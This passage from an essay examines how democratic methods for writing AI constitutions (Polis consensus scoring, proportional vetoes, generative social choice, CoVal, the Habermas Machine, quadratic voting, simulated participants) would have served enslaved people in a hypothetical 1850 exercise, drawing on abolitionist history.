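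Other principles that seem harmless today would have been dangerous in 1850. Under the public constitution, the model should give the response that is "as law abiding as possible" and should not help with unlawful acts. Helping someone escape from slavery was a federal crime, and the Fugitive Slave Act commanded "all good citizens" to assist in captures when called on. These principles would have given a model a reason to refuse the fugitive and help the slave catcher, provided it did not endorse slavery while doing so. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles and left this to the model.

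A good rule can also have little effect on the model even if it enters the constitution, because training applies the principles only to a fixed set of prompts. The team used the same prompts for the public constitution as for Anthropic's, and later said this was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles might not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A rule about slave catchers would barely change the model unless some prompts involved a user trying to find a fugitive.

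### A divided vote on slavery

Suppose participants vote on a rule that the AI should never help anyone recapture a person who has fled slavery. In one opinion group 98% agree, and in the other 10% do. The rule scores 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, far below the cut-off.

If the opposite rule is also on the ballot and everyone who rejected the first rule supports it, that rule scores 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 and also fails. The constitution then contains no rule on the subject.

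The sizes of the groups do not affect these scores. The Computational Democracy Project designed the measure this way so that even one small, united group can stop a statement that all the others support. This would protect enslaved people from a rule that the majority wanted to impose on them. But if slaveholders and their families voted alike often enough to form a group, they could also block an antislavery rule that every other participant supported.

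The two vetoes would have very different consequences because slavery already existed. If a slave catcher asked for help and there was no rule about fugitives, the model would follow the remaining principles, including the one favouring the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible".

Group-aware consensus could serve enslaved people worse than a simple majority vote. If they formed a group in which 98% supported the antislavery rule, the rule would need support from about 74% of free participants to reach the cut-off, compared with only about 42% to win a majority vote. If an abolitionist campaign raised support among free participants to 60%, the rule would win a majority vote but fail under group-aware consensus.

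There is still a reasonable case for a high bar. Most questions about a chatbot's manners can safely go unanswered, and a company may not want to train a model used by everyone on a rule that half its users hate. But vague statements do well under a high bar, because people can vote for the same words while meaning different things. A slaveholder and the woman in Virginia, for example, could both have voted for fairness. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable." The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, on its work with groups writing their own constitutions, found that people easily agreed on ideas such as "be fair" but had much more trouble defining what they meant for an AI's behaviour.

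### Enslaved people inside a larger group

Polis might not have put enslaved participants in a group of their own. Suppose they are 13.8% of the sample and all fall into one of two equal-sized groups, making up 27.6% of that group. Suppose also that every free participant supports a rule that the AI should help owners recover fugitives, and every enslaved participant rejects it. Agreement is then 72.4% in the mixed group and 100% in the other, so the rule scores 0.724 and passes by 0.001.

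The result depends on how the software divides the participants, even though nobody changes their vote:

| Where enslaved participants are | Agreement in one group | Agreement in the other | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over two equal groups | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.743 | Passes |
| All in one of two equal groups | 72.4% | 100% | 0.724 | Just passes |
| In a group of their own | 0% | 100% | 0 | Fails |

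The middle result is close enough to the threshold that the rule would pass in some runs of the exercise and fail in others. A typical statement received only about 70 votes from each group, so chance could easily move the mixed group's agreement by five percentage points.

It would probably also fail if just 5% of free participants opposed it, which would lower the score to about 0.65. There were some abolitionists in 1850, so an openly proslavery rule would have had little chance. A bigger danger is a rule that affects slavery in a way free participants might overlook, such as "The AI should help people recover their lost property." Nearly all of them might support it, though an enslaved woman would have a strong reason to vote against it.

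Whether enslaved participants got their own group would depend on the mix of statements. Polis groups participants by the largest differences in their votes across all the statements. If 270 of the 275 were about topics like accuracy and tone, enslaved people might vote much like everyone else on most of them, and the software could divide participants into those who wanted a chatty assistant and those who did not. With dozens of statements about slavery, enslaved participants would almost certainly stand out. A moderator who deleted antislavery statements as offensive would therefore make it harder for enslaved people to form their own group and block the proslavery statements that remained. Fear would have a similar effect, because an enslaved woman who voted as her owner wished would appear next to him on the map.

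Organisers can avoid this problem by defining the groups themselves. Those using Remesh, a similar platform, usually do this and score each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. If organisers had grouped participants by legal status, enslaved people would have had a dependable veto, but so would slaveholders if they had been a separate group.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes another safeguard, used in an exercise with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. AI and human experts helped write the collective statements and could have introduced mistakes, so all the participants voted on every final statement, and no AI was involved in counting the votes. Huang and colleagues describe no such vote on their merged and reworded principles.

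### Guarantees based on a group's size

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) examines vetoes that do not depend on software finding the right groups. Under a proportional veto, any group of voters can exclude a share of the candidates up to its own share of the voters, starting with those most harmful to it. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that no rule can guarantee groups a larger veto without sometimes excluding every candidate.

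Under the proportional veto, enslaved people, with 13.8% of the votes, could have excluded 37 of the 275 statements. This would probably have been enough to remove every proslavery statement, unless slaveholders submitted dozens of versions. But if 70% of free people opposed abolition, as in the earlier invented example, these opponents would be 60% of all voters and could exclude 165 statements, including every antislavery one. The constitution would then have no rule on slavery, the same result as under group-aware consensus.

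Getting a statement into the text requires a different kind of guarantee. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to condense many opinions into a short list of statements, each of which expresses a whole viewpoint. If there are n participants and k statements, the method matches each statement to about n/k people. The list must satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation, which forbids the following situation:

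1. A group contains at least n/k participants.
2. Some possible statement exists that every member of the group would rate at or above a certain level.
3. The method has matched every member to a statement they rate below that level.

With eight statements, a group needs one eighth of the participants, or 12.5%, to qualify for the guarantee, and enslaved people would qualify with 13.8%. With seven statements, the threshold is 14.3%, and they would qualify only if free abolitionists joined them. An organiser could therefore remove their guarantee by dropping one statement from the list.

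The guarantee also ensures only that at least one member of a large enough group is well matched. In a sample of 1,002 people, a group needs 126 members to qualify. Up to 125 of the 138 enslaved participants could therefore end up with statements they liked less than the antislavery one, so only 13 are guaranteed a good match. In practice, one clear antislavery statement would probably satisfy nearly all of them.

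Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, using the opinions of 100 US residents to produce five statements. They then matched each of another 100 people to one of the statements, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but with five statements, a group must make up 20% of the participants to be guaranteed a statement that represents it.

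The mathematical guarantee assumes that the language model writes the best possible statements and predicts opinions perfectly. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker version for models that are only approximately right. Roughly, the less accurate the model is, the larger a group may have to be to qualify. Enslaved people would exceed the minimum size for eight statements by only about a tenth, so they could easily lose the guarantee.

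Some selection methods also give the model very little information. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes one in which a language model chooses a consensus statement after reading profiles of 20 voters, with fields such as age, race, occupation and religion. A random set of 20 Americans in 1850 would have included fewer than three enslaved people on average, and about one set in 20 would have included none. The profiles also leave out legal status, so they might not show that a voter was enslaved.

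A representative list of opinions can contain contradictions, so it is not yet a constitution. A list of eight statements might accurately reflect the country by including one against slavery and several in its favour, but a model cannot both refuse a slave catcher and help him. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) evaluates selection methods on five measures, including consensus, proportional representation and coverage of different views, and concludes that no single strategy can optimise them all. The organisers would have to decide whether to describe the disagreement over slavery or settle it.

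### The criteria that CoVal-core keeps

Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of OpenAI survey participants' criteria for a good response to each prompt. CoVal-full has about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict. CoVal-core keeps up to four mutually compatible criteria with high average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

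Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "Refuse to help find someone who has fled slavery." Two enslaved participants and four free ones give it +10, and the other ten give it −10, for an average of −2.5. To build CoVal-core, the researchers first rewrite every criterion so that its rating is positive. This one would become an instruction to help find the fugitive, rated +2.5. That rating might be too low for the instruction to make the final four, but a minority's strongest demand could enter the rules as its opposite in this way.

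In CoVal-full, criteria that participants write themselves have an advantage because nobody else rates them. When the researchers score a model's response, they weight each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. One person's +10 therefore counts as much as an average of +5 from 16 people. This would help the woman in Virginia and a slaveholder who wrote the opposite criterion equally.

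In one published example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. In CoVal-full, participants supported both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. CoVal-core includes neither, perhaps because the two conflict. The remaining criteria are to warn about the legal risks, challenge sexist stereotypes, point out the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising.

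These criteria would produce a decent answer where discrimination is illegal. But suppose a slaveholder in 1850 had asked how to sell a child away from its mother. In most slave states there was little or no legal risk to warn him about, and the sale might have been profitable, so the moral objection would have been the most important criterion.

### What the Habermas Machine looks for

The Habermas Machine is the Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements and revises them after the members' criticisms. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 participants, who often moved closer to a shared view. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes how it chooses a statement:

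1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion.
2. A language model writes a number of possible group statements, such as 32.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank these statements.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to find the best candidates to show the group.

The first statements gave minority views about as much weight as their share of the group. The statements revised after the criticisms gave them more, which would have helped an enslaved participant who dared to criticise the draft. The prediction step might have worked against her, since the model could misjudge the preferences of someone who wrote in non-standard English.

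The system looks for common ground. A slaveholder and a woman he could buy might agree that owners should provide enough food and keep families together. Enslaved people in Berbice asked for similar improvements, which would have mattered a great deal to her but left her enslaved. If groups of five were chosen at random, nearly half would include no enslaved person, and the statements from those groups might not mention her interests.

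Changing the voting rule could help. In an earlier version of the system, researchers tried a rule that considers only the most dissatisfied member. This would often give an enslaved participant the decisive say, but it could give it to the slaveholder if he was more upset about losing her as property than she was about remaining enslaved. The rule also assumes organisers can compare the two people's dissatisfaction, and a participant can exploit that by exaggerating.

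### Recording disagreement

*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a commentary on OpenAI's grant programme, points out that many of the teams assumed they had to reach agreement on principles. It contrasts this with vTaiwan, a project whose organisers treat statements from Polis as a starting point for negotiations in person.

Beltoft and colleagues propose writing the disagreement into the constitution. Each provision can be settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision has a primary formulation and at least one minority formulation, all with equal standing in the document, and a record of who proposed each one and why. The rule against helping slave catchers could then appear in the constitution even if it lost the vote.

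Any participant can ask for a provision to be marked as contested, but the deliberative body decides. The person asking has to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, that it belongs to a constituency rather than to a few individuals, and that it concerns values rather than facts. The disagreement over slavery meets all three conditions, but a deliberative body of free men in 1850 might have decided that enslaved people were misinformed about how kind their owners were, or that only a few troublemakers objected.

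Organisers with today's norms would probably not treat slavery as contested. Beltoft and colleagues count commitments based on human rights as settled from the start, so a ban on slavery would not need to win a vote. This is surely the right result, but the enslaved participants would not have brought it about. Organisers with the norms of 1850 could have counted the right to property, including property in people, as settled in the same way.

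Even a well-meaning body can miss genuine dissent. In Beltoft and colleagues' simulation, the committee recorded 82% of genuine disagreements when nobody acted in bad faith. It missed the rest partly because it could review only 20 items per round. In runs where bad actors flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, it recorded 46% of the genuine ones on average.

Recording a minority rule might not change what the model does either. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to the people who train and deploy the model. One option they give is to make the primary formulation the default and offer the minority formulation as an alternative setting. An abolitionist society could then choose a model that refused to help slave catchers, but the slave catchers would keep using the default.

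The strongest argument for recording dissent is that later organisers can adopt it. Beltoft and colleagues compare minority formulations to dissenting opinions in court, which later majorities sometimes adopt. Justice Curtis's dissent in the Dred Scott case is a partial precedent. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment rejected Chief Justice Taney's view of citizenship and went further than Curtis by making nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen. The change took eleven years and a civil war, and Scott died in 1858, a decade before the amendment.

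### The company's final decision

After the votes and the editing, a company still decides what to use. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, a minority's views could be dropped before any reviewer saw them, because OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. In one of its two methods, a reasoning model wrote amendments and kept those that brought the Model Spec closer to the participants' rankings. If an antislavery amendment pleased 138 enslaved participants and displeased most of the other 864, it would reduce overall agreement with the rankings, and the model would discard it.

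In the other method, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted amendments. The researcher noticed, as the automated method did not, that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. A careful reader in 1850 might have noticed a few accounts of children being sold, even if those accounts barely affected the average. OpenAI warns that this method becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

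OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals against the company's safety policy, product changes already under way, practical constraints and risks that the survey could not measure. They were less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec. They set some proposals aside "based on principle or feasibility".

A review like this has a legitimate purpose, because participants judged individual responses and had little reason to consider whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. In 1850, a company with today's norms could have used its review to reject a proslavery rule that had won the vote.

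A company that shared the norms of 1850 could have used the same review to set aside the proposal from the woman in Virginia, even if most participants had supported it. Its staff could have called the rule infeasible because the Fugitive Slave Act required people to help with captures and customers in 15 states would have complained. If the company had published an account of the proposals it did not adopt, as OpenAI did, abolitionists could have campaigned against its decision, but the woman could not have overruled it.

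## Advocates, targeted recruitment and simulated participants

The voting examples assumed that enslaved people made up 13.8% of the sample, but a general process in 1850 would probably have included very few or none. Organisers who notice such a gap can let someone else speak for the missing people, seek them out, or have software imitate them. Abolitionists were already doing the first two in 1850.

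### Speaking for enslaved people

Using advocates avoids several problems. A white abolitionist in Boston was free and literate, would probably have appeared on an ordinary list of residents, and had no owner to fear. One such participant would have been enough to put the rule about slave catchers on the ballot. However, advocates may ask for the wrong things.

In 1816 a group of white men, some of them slaveholders, founded the American Colonization Society to settle free Black Americans in Africa. Many supporters thought this would help. James Forten, a rich Black sailmaker in Philadelphia, privately liked the idea of emigration too, as did several Black ministers. In January 1817 they held a public meeting to discuss it. Forten reported that at least 3,000 people came and that "not one sole" was in favour. The people at the meeting suspected that slaveholders wanted free Black people gone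 to make slavery more secure. An organiser who had consulted only Forten, probably the best-known Black businessman in the city, would have misjudged what they wanted.

Modern researchers make smaller mistakes of the same kind. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, describe a focus group they held with teachers in Kolkata. They expected the teachers to object that ChatGPT's quiz questions were too Western. The teachers didn't mind, and one worried instead that students across the country would learn to predict the questions.

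Free Black activists were closer to enslaved people than white abolitionists were, but their interests could still differ from those of the enslaved. In 1843 Henry Highland Garnet, who had escaped slavery in Maryland as a child, asked a national convention of Black men in Buffalo to endorse an address urging enslaved people to resist. A delegate from Cincinnati warned that endorsing it would endanger free Black people in and near the slave states. Frederick Douglass also opposed the address, and the convention rejected it by 19 votes to 18. Both sides had good reasons, but none of the delegates deciding what to tell enslaved people was living in slavery.

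### Who managed to escape

People who had escaped could describe slavery from experience. In August 1850, a few weeks before the Fugitive Slave Act, dozens of them met with abolitionists in Cazenovia, New York, with Douglass presiding. The meeting adopted a letter to those still enslaved, written in the name of people who had fled. It said the enslaved were entitled to take a horse, or even to kill, if escape required it. Historians usually credit the draft to Gerrit Smith, a rich white landowner, so even this letter may be better evidence of what the fugitives would agree to than of what they would have written.

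Benjamin Drew's interviews with refugees from slavery are better evidence. He published them in 1856 as *A North-Side View of Slavery*, in answer to a Boston minister who had visited the South and written a mostly reassuring book about it. Drew said he wrote while the refugees talked and changed almost nothing afterwards. Harriet Tubman told him, "I think slavery is the next thing to hell." She also said she had met hundreds of people who had escaped and none who was willing to go back.

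The people Drew met were mostly men, and many came from states near the border. The census figures on escapes show how uneven the chances were:

| State | Enslaved people, 1850 | Recorded as escaped and still missing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 90,368 | 279 | 1 in 324 |
| Kentucky | 210,981 | 96 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Mississippi | 309,878 | 41 | 1 in 7,600 |
| South Carolina | 384,984 | 16 | 1 in 24,000 |

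Maryland held under 3% of the country's enslaved people but accounted for 28% of these escapes. The figures are rough because slaveholders supplied them, but error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In a sample of newspaper advertisements for runaways, the historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger found that about four in five were male and most were in their teens or twenties. Mothers could rarely run far with small children, and many would not leave without them. Organisers who relied on refugees would therefore have heard from few of the mothers who had most to say about the sale of children.

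This bias probably matters little on whether slavery should end. It matters more for practical rules, because people who had escaped and people still enslaved could want different things. Henry Brown escaped from Richmond in 1849 by having himself posted to Philadelphia in a wooden box, and soon became famous for it. Douglass later complained that the publicity had stopped others from using the same method. A refugee might have wanted an AI model to tell everyone how people escaped, while someone still planning to escape would have wanted it not to reveal the methods.

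### Mansbridge and Táíwò on who should represent a group

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge gave a qualified defence of representation by members of one's own group in a 1999 article, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* She thinks it has costs. It can encourage the idea that all members of a group share some essential nature, and voters may hold a representative less strictly to account because she resembles them. Mansbridge argues that the benefits can outweigh these costs in four situations:

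1. The group distrusts outsiders, so its members speak more openly to one another.
2. The group's interests on an issue are still unformed, so a representative has to work them out as new questions arise.
3. Other people have long doubted that members of the group are fit to govern.
4. Past discrimination has made the group see the political system as illegitimate.

All four applied in 1850. The WPA interviews are good evidence for the first, since formerly enslaved people told Black interviewers much that they kept from white ones. The second is especially relevant to an AI constitution, because nobody in 1850 would have had a settled position on what a language model should do when asked for the address of a Black church. Someone who had hidden in one would have seen the danger, whereas a sympathetic lawyer might have taken the request for a harmless question about worship.

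The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò doubts that people who get into the room can represent those who don't. In a 2020 essay on "being-in-the-room privilege", he points out that the people worst affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, underemployed or without internet access. The group members an organiser meets have already overcome the obstacles that keep others away. If everyone in the room defers to them, the organiser may believe the whole group has been heard and stop looking for the rest.

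Douglass is an example of this, as he partly recognised. He learned to read in Baltimore, and wrote that a city slave was "almost a freeman" compared with one on a plantation. He had also worked on plantations, so he knew the difference. But very few people who had spent their lives picking cotton in Mississippi ever addressed a northern audience.

Mansbridge's argument still holds against this objection if organisers treat choosing representatives as a sampling problem. She wants several representatives who differ from one another, because no single member can speak for a whole group. A panel in 1850 might have included a field hand from the cotton states and a mother who had left children behind, as well as Douglass. Táíwò would probably still want to know who was missing. He would rather put effort into changing who can get into the room, without sending away the people already there.

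### Looking for people who are usually missed

William Still, a free Black clerk, helped fugitives who reached Philadelphia. In August 1850 a man came to his office looking for the family he had lost about forty years earlier, and Still realised the man was his brother. Still later recorded the stories of hundreds of new arrivals, partly so that other families could find one another. Witnesses kept coming to him because he offered shelter, money and onward travel, and they had a reason to answer his questions because his records might help them find their relatives.

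Present-day projects offer less. Moats and Ganguly found that of OpenAI's ten grant teams, only Inclusive.AI, a pilot, specifically targeted groups that a representative sample might neglect, and only Ubuntu-AI, also a pilot, tried to give an affected community some ownership.

#### Inclusive.AI

For *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, March 2026), the Inclusive.AI team recruited 177 people, of whom 102 were from countries in the Global South, such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria, and 75 were blind people in the United States. Participants looked at images that OpenAI's DALL·E made for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", discussed them with a chatbot and one another, then divided voting tokens among four ways of updating the model.

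The team randomly varied the voting method and the distribution of tokens. Participants used either an ordinary weighted vote or quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens spent, so 100 tokens give ten votes. Separately, either everyone received the same number of tokens or a fifth of the participants received 80% of them.

Quadratic voting can help a minority that cares intensely about one issue. Suppose 1,002 people in 1850 each have 100 tokens to spend across many proposals, and one proposal is the rule against recapturing people who have fled. The 138 enslaved participants spend all their tokens on it and get ten votes each. The 864 free participants each spend four tokens and get two votes, and 30% of them are in favour. The rule passes by 1,898 votes to 1,210, although only 397 participants support it. But slaveholders also cared intensely.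 If about 84 of the free participants came from slaveholding families and spent all their tokens against the rule, it would pass by only 1,898 to 1,882.

The experiment did not test this kind of contest, because the blind participants voted in one round and those from the Global South in another, so neither group had to win against a majority. The team mainly measured how participants experienced the process. Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer than the weighted vote and, when it was combined with equal tokens, as more meaningful for including their voice. But they rated it lower on some measures, including civil liberties. The voting method changed how people in the Global South spread their tokens, but had no clear effect among the blind participants. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that quadratic voting may give small groups too much weight.

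The recruits were also easier to reach than the word "underserved" suggests. The team found them through its own contacts, Facebook and direct messages, and accepted only people who already used generative AI. About 73% had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers also planned to work with teenagers, older adults and people of colour as groups when the project began, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Inclusive AI*. A similar search in 1850 would have found formerly enslaved people who were literate and well connected, such as Frederick Douglass.

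#### Ubuntu-AI

The Ubuntu-AI team paid African artists and designers to upload images of their work, with descriptions, to a database for machine learning. According to *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023), the team set aside $40,000 of its grant for a weekly prize of $1,000, awarded by lottery because an equal split among 40,000 contributors would have given each a dollar. Non-governmental organisations, such as artists' associations, sent invitations and vouched for the participants. A later version, *Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023), reports that the team had paid out more than $40,000, but that the software that would let contributors govern the platform was not yet ready.

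OpenAI had asked for deliberation about AI policy. Ron Eglash, the project's leader, explains in the Stamps School of Art & Design's *Ubuntu-AI* that the team proposed to democratise the economics of AI instead, and that OpenAI agreed. The team has since won university funding to explore links with Black artisans in Detroit.

A prize of $1,000 in 1850 dollars would have been attractive, since it was more than the $800 that New Yorkers raised to buy James Hamlet's freedom. But the law did not recognise an enslaved person's right to own property, so an owner could have taken the prize and asked the winner how she had won it. Organisers might have done better to hold the money for her in a free state, or to pay someone who could help her leave. Invitations through trusted groups would have worked well in Philadelphia, where Black churches and Still's committee could have vouched for people.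 They would have worked less well in rural Mississippi, where only organisations that slaveholders tolerated could operate openly.

#### STELA

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind recruited 44 Americans who identified as female, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian for small discussion groups, each of which met twice by video for 90 minutes. Participants had to speak fluent English and received $150 each. They discussed sample chatbot conversations that the researchers had chosen as borderline cases of harmful speech. Two researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules matched what people had said.

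The rules differed from those that AI developers had written. About 21% of the STELA entries concerned impartiality and none concerned human rights, whereas in Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, none concerned impartiality and 11% concerned human rights. The participants were reacting to examples of how a chatbot might talk to them or about them, so they mostly produced rules about how it should talk. The absence of entries on human rights doesn't mean that they cared little about rights.

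That design would have been risky in 1850, because an enslaved woman shown a series of insulting chatbot replies might have asked only for a more respectful model, and the researchers would not have learned what she thought about slave catchers. The researchers did ask participants in one session from each community what was missing from the examples, and added their answers for the next session. In 1850, that question would probably have been the most valuable part of the exercise.

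Later projects have given communities a larger role. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which was influenced by *STELA*, community members help collect the data for testing healthcare chatbots, and experts help define a good answer. In *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities*, residents of Ocean View, a low-income community in South Africa, designed imaginary AI tools. They wanted tools that used their local language and improved their chances of earning a living. These studies show that people will raise their own concerns when the format allows it, but neither gave a community power over a company's constitution.

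### Whether to hold separate sessions

The STELA sessions kept each community apart, which would have been essential for safety in 1850. Separate discussion also lets people work out what they want before they have to defend it. The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in 1990 that subordinated groups have often needed their own spaces for this, where they also prepare arguments for the wider public. For example, delegates to the Black conventions of the 1840s argued among themselves and then published their resolutions.

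Another advantage of STELA, which the team does not emphasise, was that nobody voted. If one researcher had noted a rule that the other had missed, it went into the list. The proposal from the woman in Virginia would very likely have been included, whereas it would have failed on Polis.

But even if no group is outvoted in drawing up a list of rules, the list may not bind anyone. Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with developers' rules but did not use their own to train a model. They also leave open what to do when communities disagree, and suggest that experts may sometimes have to correct the public. Organisers using this approach in 1850 could have printed the enslaved participants' rules in an appendix and trained the model on everyone else's.

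Separate representation can protect a group while limiting its power, as it did in New Zealand's parliament. In 1867 the parliament created four seats for Māori, most of whom could not otherwise vote because they held land communally. By population Māori should have had about 15 seats, but the number stayed at four for more than a century. Unlike the STELA participants, the Māori members could speak in every debate where the rules were made, but they had too few votes to win.

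Separate sessions therefore work best as a first stage. Enslaved participants in 1850 could have met alone and agreed on a few rules to send to the main process, whose organisers would have guaranteed either to adopt each rule or to publish their reasons for refusing it. Giving the enslaved participants a veto over rules about slavery would have been stronger, but only organisers with today's norms would have offered one.

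### Imitating the missing people

Some researchers now ask language models to stand in for survey participants. The basic method is simple:

1. The researcher writes a description of a person, such as "a 45-year-old Black woman in Georgia who works as a nurse".
2. The model answers a survey question as that person.
3. The researcher repeats this with many descriptions, in the proportions found in the population, and counts the answers.

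*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a related approach called Modular Pluralism, in which developers train a small model to represent each community and connect these models to a large general one. They can then add a community without retraining the large model.

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey participants, and its answers about how they had voted closely matched theirs. But voting is an easy test because party loyalty predicts it well. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Columbia University built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to long questionnaires. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans', and were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

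In a 2025 paper based on studies with 3,200 people, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared models' portrayals of groups with what members said about themselves and what outsiders said when imitating them. For several groups, the models' answers were more like the outsiders'. The models also gave a narrower range of answers than real members did. The researchers suggest that this happens partly because online text seldom records who wrote it, so a model learns about a group largely from text that mentions the group, whether or not a member wrote it.

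A simulated group of enslaved people could get the average right and still have this problem. It might show that 98% wanted slavery to end but miss their disagreement over whether to publicise escape routes.

#### Agents that interview a person first

Software can instead represent a particular person who has told it what she thinks. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued on her behalf with four other agents. In another, she argued with the four agents herself. In the third, a single AI model interviewed her and wrote the budget alone.

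Participants liked speaking for themselves best, being represented by an agent second, and the single model least. Having an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single model and speaking for themselves on a satisfaction questionnaire, 82% on a measure of fairness, and about 58% when participants compared the three processes directly. These are good results for a first attempt, but the other four members of each discussion were always software representing invented people, so no participant had to rely on an agent to face a human opponent.

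Two other findings would have mattered in 1850. When the team first had agents representing invented people write policy statements, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in all 1,000 discussions, and the invented people were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because they force a real choice. Agents for a slaveholder and for a woman he owned might similarly have settled on a statement about humane treatment. In another experiment, with almost 6,000 discussions, agents instructed to write at length or to cooperate less had more influence. Enslaved people had learned to sound agreeable to strangers, so an agent that copied this manner would have put them at a disadvantage.

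An agent would still have had advantages over a meeting. It could have argued with a slaveholder under an alias, at no immediate risk to the woman it represented, and without getting tired or intimidated. But somebody would have had to reach her and gain her trust before the agent could interview her. Anthis and colleagues describe their agents as a way to amplify human input and advise against using them to replace it.

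#### What a model could learn from surviving texts

If the organisers could not reach any enslaved people, they would have to rely on a model's training data. Suppose they had trained a model on everything in print in the United States by the end of 1851. The training data would have included Douglass's autobiography and a few dozen other narratives, but far more advertisements, sermons, court reports and farming journals in which free people described enslaved people. That year Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor, even published a theory that running away was a disease. If prompted to answer as a field hand in Mississippi, such a model might well have portrayed a contented man.

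In late 2025 a team that included economists at the University of Zurich described a family of language models trained only on text from before chosen dates, the earliest being 1913. The developers warn that the models are no substitute for public opinion and that they reflect published writing, which leans towards educated people and dominant views.

A current model would do much better on slavery, because its training data also includes Harriet Jacobs, the WPA interviews and a century and a half of historical research. It would almost certainly object to helping a slave catcher. But much of that material exists because slavery ended and people then collected the testimony. Organisers in 1850 could not have had it, and organisers today lack the equivalent for people whose mistreatment is still poorly documented. A model's success at representing enslaved people is therefore weak evidence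 that it can represent workers in a scam compound.

Researchers validate simulated participants by comparing them with real ones, so they cannot easily check the simulations when the real participants are missing. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, which suggests that errors would be larger for the people who are hardest to reach.

Simulated accounts are also not testimony. If a model writes ten accounts of the sale of children, they give a doubtful reader no evidence that the sales happened, because the model would write them on request either way. In 2024 William Agnew and colleagues, including Stevie Bergman of the STELA team, reviewed proposals to replace human participants with language models. They argued that the practice conflicts with the reasons for involving people, which include giving them some power over the result.

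The best case for simulating enslaved participants is that their views would usually be missing otherwise. Organisers who cannot find any enslaved participants still have to write a constitution, and a model can help them think of objections they would miss on their own. If they asked a current model how an enslaved woman might react to "The AI should help people recover their lost property", it would probably answer straight away that slaveholders could use the rule against her. This costs almost nothing and endangers nobody. Simulations also improve when models have more detailed information about the people they simulate. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. The agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, and they were less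 biased across racial and political groups than agents built from demographic descriptions.

This strongly supports using simulation to find problems, but gives little reason to let simulated participants vote. Park's agents worked well because the researchers had first interviewed more than a thousand people. If organisers filled 138 places with simulated enslaved people, they could report a balanced sample while deciding, through their choice of model and prompt, what those participants said.

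With such a model, organisers in 1850 could have asked it to list rules that might harm enslaved people, then taken the list to the refugees in Canada and asked them what was missing.
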